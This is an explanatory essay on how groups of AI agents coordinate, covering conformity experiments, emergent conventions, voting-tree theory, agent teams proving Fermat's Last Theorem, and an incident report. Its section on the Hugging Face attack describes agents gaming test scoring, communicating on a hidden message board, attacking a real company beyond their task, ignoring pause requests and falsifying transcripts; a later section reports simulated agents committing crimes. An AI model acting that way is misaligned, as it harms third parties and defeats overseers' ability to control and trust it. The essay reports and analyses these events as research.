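Interaction produces a threshold when agents can see one another's choices. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025) studied whether agents converge on one of two options when they have no reason to prefer either. Their paper, *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, appeared in *Science Advances* in 2026 as *AI agents can coordinate via majority following beyond human scale*.

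The options were arbitrary letters, such as "k" and "z", and each group started evenly split. At every step, the program picked one agent at random and showed it a list of all the other agents, under random names, with the option each supported. The agent then replied with its choice. It had no memory of earlier steps, did not see its previous choice, and received no instruction to agree. De Marzo and colleagues also kept swapping the two labels at random to cancel any slight preference for one letter. They avoided labels such as "yes" and "no" because models strongly favour "yes".

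In groups of 50 agents, with about ten turns each, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached unanimity in all 20 runs. Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. Llama 3 70B moved towards agreement but did not reach unanimity in the time allowed.

To explain the difference, De Marzo and colleagues measured how an agent responds to majorities of different sizes. Let *m* be the lead of the first option, meaning its supporters minus the other option's supporters, divided by the size of the group. It runs from −1 to 1. The probability that an agent chooses the first option is approximately

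*P*(*m*) = (tanh(β*m*) + 1) / 2

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, and β, the "majority force", measures how strongly the agent follows the majority. The agent chooses at random if β is 0 and always joins the majority if β is very large. The formula fitted every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo, which tended to go slightly against small majorities. It also describes the Curie–Weiss model, a simple model of a magnet in which every atom tends to point the same way as most of the others.

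The critical value is β = 1. Suppose 30 of 50 agents support the first option, so *m* is 0.2. The middle column of the table gives the chance that the next agent to choose will join this 60% majority, and the last column gives the majority that a very large group eventually settles on.

| β | Chance of joining a 60% majority | Eventual majority |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | None |
| 1 | 60% | None |
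| 1.1 | 61% | 75% |
| 1.5 | 65% | 93% |
| 2 | 69% | 98% |
| 3 | 77% | 99.7% |

When β is below 1, agents join a majority less often than its size would suggest, so it shrinks back to an even split. When β is above 1, a small majority attracts more than its share of agents and grows until new recruits balance the agents who leave at random. The equilibrium lead *m*\* satisfies *m*\* = tanh(β*m*\*), and is roughly √(3(β − 1)) just above the critical value β = 1.

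This transition is continuous. At β = 1.01 the eventual majority is only 59%, and it approaches 50% as β falls towards 1. But the behaviour changes in kind at the critical value. A large group makes a lasting collective choice only above that value, although nothing in the rules favours either letter. This is the broken symmetry that Anderson described in molecules. A researcher who looked only for jumps would miss this transition, and comparing only Claude 3 Haiku with Claude 3 Opus might wrongly suggest a jump.

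### Why agreement has a size limit

A lasting majority need not be unanimous. De Marzo and colleagues distinguish three regimes in a group of *N* agents, with a second boundary at about β = ½ ln *N*.

| Regime | Condition | In a group of 50 | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | β below 1 | β below 1 | Support hovers around an even split |
| Partial coordination | β between 1 and ½ ln *N* | β from 1 to 1.96 | A majority lasts, but some agents keep dissenting |
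| Full coordination | β above ½ ln *N* | β above 1.96 | The group soon becomes unanimous |

In a unanimous group, each agent dissents with a probability of about *e*<sup>−2β</sup>, so the expected number of dissenters is about *Ne*<sup>−2β</sup>. The second boundary, β = ½ ln *N*, is where this number falls to one. When it is well below one, the last dissenter soon conforms by chance. When it is well above one, the group reaches unanimity only if many agents conform at once, and the average wait for this grows exponentially with the size of the group.

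For most of the models, β also fell as groups grew. A model's critical size is the group size at which its falling β meets the rising boundary. De Marzo and colleagues estimated it at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the boundary at 1,000 agents, the largest size they tested. More capable models generally had larger critical sizes, which they compare with the size of informal human groups. Performance on simple counting tasks did not decline in a similar way as lists got longer, so an inability to count long lists probably doesn't explain the fall in β.

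In another simulation, a group split in two whenever its members failed to agree, and each part then tried again. A group of 150 Llama 3 70B agents kept splitting until the parts were small enough to be stable. One part with 25 agents, just below the estimated limit, quickly became unanimous.

The critical sizes are approximate because the boundary ½ ln *N* is itself an approximation. They mark where waiting times become impractical, which is a less sharp limit than the phase transition at β = 1. De Marzo and colleagues checked the predicted waiting times with only five runs for most group sizes, and the check of GPT-4 Turbo with 1,000 agents was a single run. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

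The evidence that interaction matters is much stronger. Fifty agents choosing at random, without seeing one another's choices, would be unanimous about once in 560 trillion attempts, so no realistic number of attempts could explain unanimity in all 20 runs. But agreement on a meaningless letter is a very limited accomplishment, since a program could achieve it immediately by assigning every agent the letter "k". De Marzo told Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, that the results show a basic ingredient of cooperation but not that agents can work together on complex tasks. De Marzo also told Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, that goals or rewards should make coordination easier.

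The transition is also largely predictable from individual agents. *P*(*m*) describes how one agent responds to a list of choices, so a tester can measure it by showing a single agent made-up lists. β can be estimated only if some of those lists contain a majority.

### Abrupt switches when agents have a preference

*Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) describes about fifty years of research by physicists on transitions from disorder to order in models of human opinion. In many of these models, one option starts with an advantage, for example because it is the status quo. This can make an otherwise smooth transition abrupt.

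De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeated the experiment with nine models and 100 pairs of meaningful options, from political positions to cats and dogs. They added a bias *h* to the formula:

*P*(*m*) = (tanh(β(*m* + *h*)) + 1) / 2

A bias of 0.2 towards an option has the same effect on an agent as an extra lead of 0.2 for that option. If β is above 1 and the bias is weak, the group has two stable states, one on each side, and can stay on the side that its members disfavour. This is possible as long as the size of *h* is below

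*h*<sub>c</sub> = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For β = 2 the limit is about 0.27. Just below it, a large group can hold an 85% majority for the disfavoured option. Just above it, that state no longer exists, and the group moves to a majority of about 99% for the other option. A tiny change in the agents' preference can therefore reverse the group's position.

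Groups of 50 agents running Gemma 3 27B behaved this way when they chose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". They consistently settled on self-identification when they started evenly split, but almost every run stayed with biological sex classification when 90% of the agents started with it. Given a choice between renewable energy and fossil fuels, the groups moved to renewable energy from every starting point, because the bias toward it was too strong for a second stable state to exist.

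The formula put more than 60% of the pairs for Gemma 3 27B in the region with two stable states, about 60% for a small Gemini model and 30% for GPT-5 Mini. To check the boundary, De Marzo and colleagues started groups with 95% of agents on the disfavoured side, using 20 random pairs per model and ten runs per pair. The boundary correctly separated the pairs for which groups stayed on that side from those for which they returned to the favoured side. They call a group "misaligned" if it settles on the opposite side from the one it would reach from an even start. A group that ends up preferring cats when it would normally have chosen dogs is misaligned in this sense, so the term doesn't imply that the outcome is harmful.

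They also added agents with fixed opinions and gradually shifted the pressure from one side to the other and back. The groups switched abruptly and at a different point in each direction, a dependence on history called hysteresis. Some of the gap between the two points may be due to slow adjustment, because the groups had only 50 steps to settle after each change. If a step is one agent's turn, as in the main experiment, that is about one turn per agent. The runs from different starting points are better evidence of two stable states.

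### Conventions without a list of votes

Agents can also reach agreement without seeing the whole group. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli paired agents at random in populations of 24. Each agent picked a letter from a list of ten, gaining 100 points if it matched its partner's letter and losing 50 if it did not. Agents remembered only their last five encounters, and the prompt did not mention a wider population.

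At first, most pairs failed to match. Several letters were about equally popular for a while, then one quickly took over. Three of the four models reached a shared convention by round 15, while Llama 2 70B, the least advanced, took longer. Populations of 200 also converged in a similar number of rounds. No agent had an incentive to produce a population-wide convention, so it arose from many local attempts to match.

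In one experiment, populations of agents running Llama 3.1 70B chose between only Q and M, and came to favour M as their convention. With an empty memory, agents picked M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even choice. They picked it 48.7% of the time on their second turn and 56.3% on their third, and later encounters reinforced the lead. Flint Ashery and colleagues call this result a collective bias that arises without individual bias.

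Their data also show that the bias arises because the model treats the letters differently after certain histories. An agent that had tried M, then Q, and failed both times went back to M 85% of the time, but an agent that had tried Q, then M, and failed both times went back to Q only 45% of the time. The model is therefore "unbiased" only in the sense that it shows no bias on the first move. Interaction creates those histories and amplifies the difference, though a tester could have found the asymmetry by giving one agent a made-up memory.

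A convention can have a tipping point too. Flint Ashery and colleagues introduced a committed group of agents that always used the other letter. The whole population switched if this group was large enough, and otherwise settled into a mixture. The critical share ranged from 2% for Llama 3 70B (one agent in a population of 48) to 67%, a majority, for Llama 2 70B. Populations running Llama 3.1 70B abandoned the weaker convention without any committed agents. In a comparable experiment with people, the critical share was about 25%.

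These percentages depend on the set-up. For most of the models, the critical share was the smallest that changed the convention within 30 rounds, so it might be lower in a longer experiment. The Llama 3 70B agents also had a shorter memory than the others. The wide range still shows that a threshold measured on one model, or on people, is a poor guide to another model's.

Critics objected that the models might be reproducing what they had learned about such games in training, and that it is trivial for an agent to repeat a word that has just worked. The research group replied in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that the rules are standard in this field and that individual agents repeating successful words does not explain the collective bias or the tipping points. The reply is persuasive about the role of interaction, since an agent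 with a memorised strategy still needs other agents to arrive at a shared letter. It is less persuasive about novelty, because a standard mathematical model of the game had already predicted that agents would converge.

### When votes pass through a hierarchy

In all these experiments, agents only had to agree. On tasks with a right answer, a group also has to preserve what its members know. Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, analyse this problem for a tree of agents. The agents at the bottom vote on a yes-or-no question. Each node above them takes the majority of *b* incoming votes and passes the result up, until the top node gives the group's answer.

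Liu and colleagues measure each agent's edge over chance, which is twice its accuracy minus one. An accuracy of 55% is an edge of 0.10. Three things determine what a layer of the tree does to a small edge:

- **Message fidelity, γ,** is the share of the edge that survives being passed on. If one vote in twenty arrives reversed, γ is 0.9.
- **Correlation, ρ,** is the probability that all the inputs to a node share a single vote. Otherwise they are independent.
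- **Majority gain, *f*′(0),** is the factor by which a vote among *b* independent inputs multiplies a very small edge. It is 1.5 for three inputs and 1.875 for five.

Together they give the gain per layer:

α = γ(ρ + (1 − ρ)*f*′(0))

If three independent agents are each right 55% of the time, their majority is right 57.5% of the time, so the edge grows from 0.10 to 0.15. With γ = 0.9 and ρ = 0.2, the gain α is 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 1.5) = 1.26, so each layer increases a small edge by about a quarter. Liu and colleagues prove that as layers are added, the edge shrinks towards zero if α is at most 1 and grows to a fixed level if α is above 1. The table applies their formulas to trees with three inputs per node.

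| Fidelity, γ | Correlation, ρ | Gain, α | Accuracy of a very deep tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.26 | 97% |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.04 | 78% |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.99 | 50% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.98 | 50% |

Liu and colleagues describe the transition as sharp, and the boundary at α = 1 is exact. But the final accuracy rises continuously from 50% as α passes 1, much as the majority does in the experiment with two letters. In practice, designers whose systems are just below the boundary may add layers to improve the answer and make it worse.

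Correlation alone cannot push a tree below the boundary, because α is above 1 for any ρ below 1 if messages arrive perfectly. But correlation leaves less room for communication errors. At ρ = 0.85, the top of the range Bertalanič and Fortuna found for debating models, a three-input tree can tolerate only about 3.5% of votes arriving reversed. This comparison is rough because the two papers measure correlation slightly differently.

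Liu and colleagues prove that one aggregator able to read every original message can do at least as well as any tree of agents, a result similar to Tran and Kiela's. Suppose 243 agents are each right 55% of the time, with γ = 0.9 and ρ = 0.2. Passing their votes through five layers gives an accuracy of about 65%, while a single vote among all of them gives about 85%. A tree becomes useful when there are too many messages for one model to read. A chain in which agents only relay a result is worse than a tree, since ten handovers at γ = 0.9 leave 35% of the original edge.

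### When a tree beats one agent on the same budget

Liu and colleagues then compare a tree with one agent that spends the whole budget. They assume that the single agent's edge grows as a power of its computation. While the tree's edge is still small, it grows as a power of the number of agents, with exponent

*s* = ln α / ln *b*

For the tree with α = 1.26 and three inputs, *s* is 0.21, so ten times the budget multiplies the edge by about 1.6. If the single agent's exponent is 0.1, the same increase multiplies its edge by only about 1.3, and the tree overtakes it once the budget is large enough to make up for the computation used for messages. If the single agent's exponent is 0.3, its edge doubles, and giving one agent more computation is better. With majority votes, *s* cannot exceed 0.5.

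The comparison holds only until the tree approaches its fixed level. After that, extra agents add almost nothing, and the money is better spent on longer messages or on agents whose errors are less similar.

The theory makes the matched-budget question precise, but it is not yet a sound basis for forecasting how real teams will perform. Liu and colleagues checked the boundary by simulating votes that follow their own assumptions, with five inputs per node and trees 10 and 30 layers deep. A full 30-layer tree of this kind would have almost 10<sup>21</sup> agents at the bottom. The results agreed closely with the formula, which confirms the mathematics but does not show that language-model agents behave this way. Liu and colleagues also cite Kim and colleagues' finding that teams help less when a single agent is already strong. That finding is compatible with the theory but too uncertain to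 be a strong test, and Kim and colleagues did not measure γ or use trees of majority votes.

### Telling a transition from a scoring artefact

A steep curve alone cannot show which of these explanations is right. Researchers can tell them apart by changing the scoring, the group and the communication one at a time.

| What researchers do | Result if scoring creates the jump | Result if interaction creates a transition |
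|---|---|---|
| Rescore the same runs with partial credit | The jump becomes a gradual slope | The graded measure also changes course at the threshold |
| Stop agents from seeing one another's output | The jump remains | The threshold disappears |
| Enlarge the group without changing how members respond | No sharpening around a fixed threshold | The change sharpens around a fixed threshold |
| Raise the condition past the threshold, then lower it slowly | The curve is the same in both directions | An abrupt transition can reverse at a different point; a continuous one retraces its path |
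| Repeat many runs close to the threshold | Ordinary variation between runs | In a continuous transition, unusually large and slow swings |

No single test in the table is enough on its own. The third test should be used with the second, because a majority vote sharpens with group size even though the voters never communicate. The third test is also hard to run on language models, because β often falls as the list of agents gets longer. Hysteresis is good evidence of an abrupt transition, but its absence is not evidence against a continuous one.

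An advance prediction is more convincing than a curve fitted afterwards. Researchers could measure how individual agents respond to their peers, calculate the point at which the group's behaviour should change, and then test groups on both sides of it. The follow-up by De Marzo and colleagues comes closest to this approach, since the fitted values of β and *h* indicated which groups would stay on the disfavoured side.

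Researchers could apply the same approach to tasks that matter more than choosing letters. In Park and colleagues' puzzle game LP85, most teams of five succeeded where no single agent did. This large difference between two team sizes doesn't show whether the gain is sudden. To find out, researchers could also run teams of two, three and four, record how far each run gets and whether it finishes, and repeat the runs with the shared log switched off.

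## What large groups of AI agents have done so far

Most experiments described so far used small groups, short tasks or choices without consequences. In the second half of 2026, AI companies published details of much larger groups that worked for days. Two of these groups proved a famous theorem, and a third attacked a company. These cases are closer to what developers hope for and what safety researchers fear, but they are harder to interpret than controlled experiments.

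### Two computer-checked proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem

In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of its Claude agents had written in 11 days in August. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> = *c*<sup>*n*</sup> for any whole number *n* greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, in 129 pages. Formalising such a proof means rewriting it in a language that a computer can check, in this case Lean, with every obvious step spelt out. Mathematicians had expected this to take years. The mathematics was already known, so the difficulty lay in writing 13 million lines of argument without a gap.

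The agents used Prove2Me, a platform designed by Tianyi Peng and collaborators at Columbia University. It stores a graph that links each statement to the smaller statements needed to prove it. An agent can split a statement, pick an unproved piece that is ready to work on, or search plain-language descriptions for a result to reuse. Claude's first attempts, without the platform, failed. The agents had some early success, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. DAPLab (2026), a Columbia lab, also reports that early attempts without Prove2Me failed. Peng now works at Anthropic, so both accounts come from people with a stake in the platform.

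Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the run, shows some of the ways the agents helped one another. Before an agent worked on a statement, other agents usually checked that it was true as written, which caught several false statements early. On the third day, one agent pointed out that another's planned proof rested on a false claim, and the second agent dropped the plan. On the fourth, an agent noticed that another had estimated that a lemma would take a few days, although it depended on a theorem that the project estimated would take months. Claude chose most of the excerpts in the timeline, so they are examples rather than a representative sample. They also don't show whether a second agent was necessary, because a single agent reviewing its own statements in a fresh session might have caught many of the same errors.

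The researchers wrote the one-line statement of the theorem and no other mathematics. They occasionally commented on priorities, for example by asking the agents to finish a particular theorem soon. The agents followed a published, simplified version of Wiles's argument and adapted 106 files from earlier human projects.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second proof, which a team of 1,000 agents produced without Prove2Me and without a researcher steering them.

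| | First proof (August 2026) | Second proof (published November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | One lead and 999 helpers |
| Model | Internal model, roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 | Early version of Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Text generated | About 6 billion tokens | A third as much |
| Length of proof | 13 million lines | A seventh as long |
| Coordination | Prove2Me, with occasional human comments on priorities | Shared database and code repository, with 19 automatic reminders to the lead of the time left |
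| Mathematics supplied | Statement of the theorem and existing Lean libraries | 60 statements to prove, their definitions, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 lemmas from the first proof |

The agents in the second team used the database to claim tasks, share notes and log finished work. Anthropic told the lead to split the problem and assign the parts, and told the helpers to expect work from the lead. It gave the agents no other guidance on how to organise themselves.

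The second team finished about nine times faster, but this can't be credited to its larger number of agents, because it also used a newer model and started with 47 finished lemmas and a list of 59 intermediate milestones. Choosing good milestones is a large part of planning a proof, and the first team had to choose its own. The experiment does show that a team can succeed without a platform built for mathematics, though the second team still had a shared record, which the failed early attempts apparently lacked.

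Anthropic also ran teams of 100 agents on one shared machine. More than half of these runs had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. Because of these failures, Anthropic later gave each of the 1,000 agents its own virtual machine. The failures are not evidence of whether 100 agents coordinate better than 1,000.

Working alone on either proof, an agent that wrote 100 tokens a second without a break would need almost two years to write six billion tokens, and nearly eight months to write two billion. At anything like that speed, it could not have finished in 28.7 hours. If the deadline is one of the stated conditions, only the team has the capability. But this advantage is close to mere accumulation, which Hammond and colleagues do not count as emergence.

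Without the deadline, a single agent might eventually finish the project. Lean rejects a faulty step whoever wrote it, and a graph like Prove2Me's would store what the agent could not keep in memory. The early failures happened because agents lost track of the project, and Anthropic fixed this with a better record, not more agents.

A thousand agents working separately, however, would have had no realistic chance, because each would have had only about two million tokens, a thousandth of what the second proof took. The agents therefore had to communicate to divide the job, though a single agent with all the tokens might have been able to do it alone. The September account includes no run with one agent. Such a run would be informative even if it did not reach the theorem. Researchers could give one agent and a team the same statements, the same database and the same number of tokens, then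 compare how many statements each proved.

### Four agents sort four numbers

*Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (2026), the first in a series of tutorials from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, explains how to train a group of only four agents to share information. All four ran the same very small model, Qwen3-0.6B. Each received a whole number from 1 to 99 and knew only that number and its teammates' names. The team succeeded if one agent submitted all four numbers in order, so the agents had to communicate, which they did by sending and reading messages.

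Ben Burtenshaw and Kashif Rasul, who ran the experiment, rewarded the team as a whole for success and subtracted a penalty for the text it generated. After 75 training updates, the success rate had risen from 6.56% to 82.34%, and teams generated 37.4% less text per attempt on average, according to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西's *Hugging Face工程师新研究* (2026). These rates are averages over the first five and the last five updates, according to a Japanese summary, oaoage's *TRL* (2026). The trained team also solved 26 of 32 problems kept out of training, so it had learned more than the answers to particular examples.

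Given eight attempts per problem, the untrained team succeeded at least once on 37.5% of problems, using about 103,000 tokens on each. This is close to the 42% expected from eight independent attempts with a 6.6% chance of success each. The trained team solved 82.3% in one attempt, using about 8,000 tokens. Training evidently helped far more than repeated attempts did, although the token counts exclude the computation used for training.

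The agents' interaction clearly mattered, since an agent that guessed its teammates' numbers would be right about once in 160,000 attempts. But the task requires interaction only because Burtenshaw and Rasul hid three of the four numbers from each agent. An agent that could see all four would need no messages, and a line of ordinary code can sort them. A number from 1 to 99 carries less than seven bits of information, so the team generated about 8,000 tokens to get three numbers, or roughly 20 bits, to one of its members.

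The agents learned to exchange information during training. They all ran the same trained model, so each copy has that skill, much as a hide-and-seek agent has its skill with ramps. The experiment is good evidence that a very small model can learn to communicate from a shared reward. It does not show that a team beats one agent, because it included no test against a single agent that had the same budget and knew all the numbers. 智东西 reports that later tutorials will compare teams with single agents at equal budgets, on tasks that one agent can also complete.

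### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face was the target of the most serious incident so far involving a large group of agents. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with its public models, and did not yet know which model had driven the attack. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were responsible.

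Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
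| 12 May | During training, an OpenAI agent leaves a note for other agents on a shared internal system |
| Late May | An internal OpenAI team notices an agent using such messages |
| Early July | OpenAI rebuilds the system after an outage, which erases the messages |
| 7–8 July | OpenAI restarts its security tests, and agents create a new message board |
| 11 July | Hundreds of agents join an attack on Hugging Face |
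| 12–13 July | Most of the agents stop running, and Hugging Face locks out the rest |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI detects unusual activity, connects it to the attack and discloses its role |

To test how well its models could exploit security flaws, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Many of the tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never correctly answered 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. One agent stuck on an impossible task posted a request for help, and others found it and replied. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Around 95% ran an internal research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

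The agents tried to find out how the test was scored so that they could appear to pass it without solving their tasks. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about the scoring. They wrongly assumed that the scorer would examine how they had reached their answers. OpenAI concludes that these efforts did not raise their scores.

Some agents searched for weaknesses, some handled communication, and others assigned work. One coordinator took over the notes of an agent that had less of its computing budget left, then sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Recipients often passed on parts of the work, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received a job that traced back to this coordinator. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) calls the result a "sprawling hierarchy",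 which suggests more order than Wijk and colleagues describe. As the attack on Hugging Face grew, other agents, not this coordinator, became its main organisers.

Coordination often broke down. Agents overwrote one another's work and ignored requests to pause. One announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, received none and went ahead. Some agents read the board, judged that the activity was wrong and left.

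### Was the coordination instructed, copied or new?

OpenAI had intended to keep these agents apart, and had told each one to solve its own task in a specified way. Nobody instructed them to cooperate. However, OpenAI trains its models partly on tasks in which agents delegate work and talk to one another, and it believes that the unauthorised communication started as a generalisation from this training. Such communication became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the internal model. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) cites evidence that training may have inadvertently reinforced some of the behaviour behind the incident.

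The July message board was the second. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour had appeared in OpenAI's research environment more than two months before the incident. When OpenAI rebuilt the affected system, the July agents lost access to the earlier messages, but the model kept whatever it had learned in training. The July agents therefore probably did not invent their board entirely from scratch, even though the earlier messages had been deleted.

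Individual agents invented the convention of using separate mailboxes, and the group's contribution was to adopt it. At first, agents posted everything to one long list. On the evening of 9 July, one agent created a separate mailbox for replies and announced it, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent found the list unwieldy and had the same idea, apparently without knowing of the first attempt. This time others replied. About eight hours after that, an agent inspected a third agent's mailbox and copied the arrangement for itself.

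On 13 July, an agent accidentally posted under another agent's name and triggered an unwanted action. Agents then adopted another convention, attaching digital signatures to important messages so that others could check who had sent them. By the end of that day, at least 19 agents had set up signatures and sent 429 signed messages. However, at least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

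Mailboxes, vetoes and digital signatures are common in human organisations and appear in language models' training data, so the agents did not have to invent the ideas. But nobody had arranged for them to introduce these particular conventions to solve their own group's problems. The psychologist Morris (2026), in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, argues that the agents formed a "tribe" with shared norms and institutions, and that this behaviour emerged spontaneously. The record supports the claim about norms quite well. The claim that the behaviour was spontaneous is harder to defend, because OpenAI had trained its models to work in groups and had seen earlier message boards form during training.

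### Could one agent have carried out the attack?

Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached several milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. For some of these, the reason is that an agent stops running once it submits its work, so it cannot use anything it might learn from the scoring. Other agents can use that information if it reaches them, so some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own result and could benefit only others. Agents running one after another could have done the same by leaving notes, but they would also be a multi-agent system because they would affect one another through those notes.

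The case is less clear for the attack on Hugging Face itself. Individual agents made the main breakthroughs and shared them on the message board, which let hundreds of others build on them. With tens of thousands of agents at work, at least one is likely to make a rare discovery. If each agent independently had a 1 in 5,000 chance, 20,000 agents would make at least one such discovery 98% of the time. Both the number of attempts and the communication between agents probably mattered, but the published evidence cannot separate their effects.

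A comparison with isolated agents would help, but all of Wijk and colleagues' transcripts come from agents that used the message board. The researchers also had no access to the internal model, so they could not repeat the test with communication switched off. OpenAI likewise believes that the agents achieved much more by pooling their work than any one of them might have alone, but its public summary includes no experiment that measures the difference.

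The evidence about coordination has other weaknesses. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the reading, and they warn that it made errors and may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the group was. Agents had also deliberately falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts, although every case the investigators found was a small test. OpenAI could remove non-public information before publication, and the investigators say it redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

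The evidence for the scale of the attack is firmer. In a separate technical timeline, Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The timeline provides much less evidence about whether the agents were following a common plan.

### Simulated societies

The way a group of agents tends to behave can be interesting even if the group achieves nothing. The AI company Emergence built a simulated world, Emergence World, in which agents run alongside one another for weeks or months. According to Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, the platform has more than 40 virtual environments and gives agents live real-world news and weather. In this world, agents running common language models went on crime sprees. The company argues that ordinary tests resemble exams and are too short and tidy to reveal such behaviour. Its researchers attribute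 the crimes to the agents having had time to develop distinct personalities.

This explanation would be more convincing with a comparison between short and long runs of the same society. It would also help to test one agent among neighbours that follow a fixed script. If that agent still turned to crime, the tendency would come largely from the model, and the society would only have provided an opportunity. Either way, the crimes would not be a group capability, because a single agent can steal from a neighbour without help.

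Showing that one model produces a more peaceful society than another requires many runs. Suppose five models each run one society, and every society has a 50% chance of collapse regardless of its model. There is a 94% chance that at least one society would collapse and at least one would survive, which an observer could easily mistake for a difference between models. Adding more agents to each society would not solve the problem, because agents that influence one another are not independent observations. In Flint Ashery and colleagues' naming game, small differences in early encounters grew into a convention for the whole population, and a simulated society offers many more opportunities for this to happen. The live feeds also make comparison harder, because societies that start in different weeks receive different news.

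It is also uncertain how far the results apply outside the simulation. Emergence chose the environments and the actions available in them, and a theft there harms no real person. An agent that recognises this may behave as it would in a game. The attack on Hugging Face is better evidence of how agents behave in real conditions, because many agents noted in their reasoning that they were acting against a real company outside the scope of their task, and most of them continued.

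### Is there now a case of collective agency?

In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no case of collective agency among advanced AI agents. A more recent group would count as a case only if it had a goal or capability that could not simply be credited to its members or to the people who set it up.

Researchers gave the teams that proved Fermat's Last Theorem their goal. The number-sorting team needed to interact because its designers had divided the information among its members. A wave of crime in a simulated society is a pattern of behaviour, but not necessarily a goal of the society as a whole.

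The Hugging Face incident is a much stronger candidate, because treating the group as having a goal helps predict what it did. On 11 July, after one agent announced a breakthrough, the share of active agents that took part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. What the group was working on was a better predictor of a newcomer's behavior than the newcomer's assigned task. Projects also continued when an agent dropped out. In one case, the agent in charge of a shared file stopped responding, so a teammate announced a countdown, waited for objections and took over.

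One objection is that the group's goal was only the sum of its members' goals. Nearly all the agents ran the same model, and many faced similar impossible tasks, so they might have settled on similar plans without influencing one another. But this does not easily explain why so many changed course after reading a message, and it does not explain why some gave up their own chance of success to gather information for the rest. Those agents often gave up less than it seems, though, because many of the agents believed they had already spoiled their own results.

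The agents also differed from termites in that many of them reasoned explicitly about helping a "collective", whereas a termite needs no concept of a mound. That makes the group more like an organisation whose members know its purpose. The group can still have a goal under Hammond and colleagues' definition, which depends on prediction and not on what the members understand.

On balance, the incident is a case of collective agency in this modest sense, so the 2025 statement no longer describes the evidence. The case for a new collective capability is weaker, because it rests on the investigators' judgement of what one agent could have done. The group was short-lived. Early on 12 July, a large share of its members stopped running at the same moment, probably because an outside process ended them, and the attack soon wound down. A later set of agents found the message board and also began signing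 messages. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate what those agents did next, because it fell outside the agreed dates of their investigation.

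## Comparisons with organisations, markets and animal groups

People often explain groups of AI agents by comparing them with companies, markets, ant colonies or tribes. Such a comparison is useful if both groups share a mechanism, because researchers can then use that mechanism to predict how the AI group will behave in untested conditions, but it is misleading if the resemblance is only superficial.

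### Division of labour and the cost of coordination

Adam Smith's pin factory (1776) is the classic case of a group that produces far more than its members could separately. Ten workers who divided about eighteen steps among themselves made about 48,000 pins a day, while Smith doubted that an untrained person working alone could make twenty. He argued that dividing the work raised output because people get better at a step they repeat, lose no time moving between different kinds of work, and invent tools for the step they know.

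Most of the gains from division of labour carry over badly to language-model agents. An agent doesn't become more skilful by repeating a step unless it keeps useful notes or somebody trains the model further, and it can change jobs with little more than new instructions. When Li converted teams into single agents with several skills, the single agents did about as well as the teams. Working in parallel does carry over and saves time, but it is close to mere accumulation.

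The economist Ronald Coase asked in 1937 why firms exist if people can buy every service they need on a market. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) summarises his answer, which is that using a market has its own costs because a buyer has to find a supplier, agree on terms and enforce them. An employer can give instructions instead, but organising people inside a firm also costs money. The firm's boundary lies where one more task would cost as much to organise inside as to buy outside.

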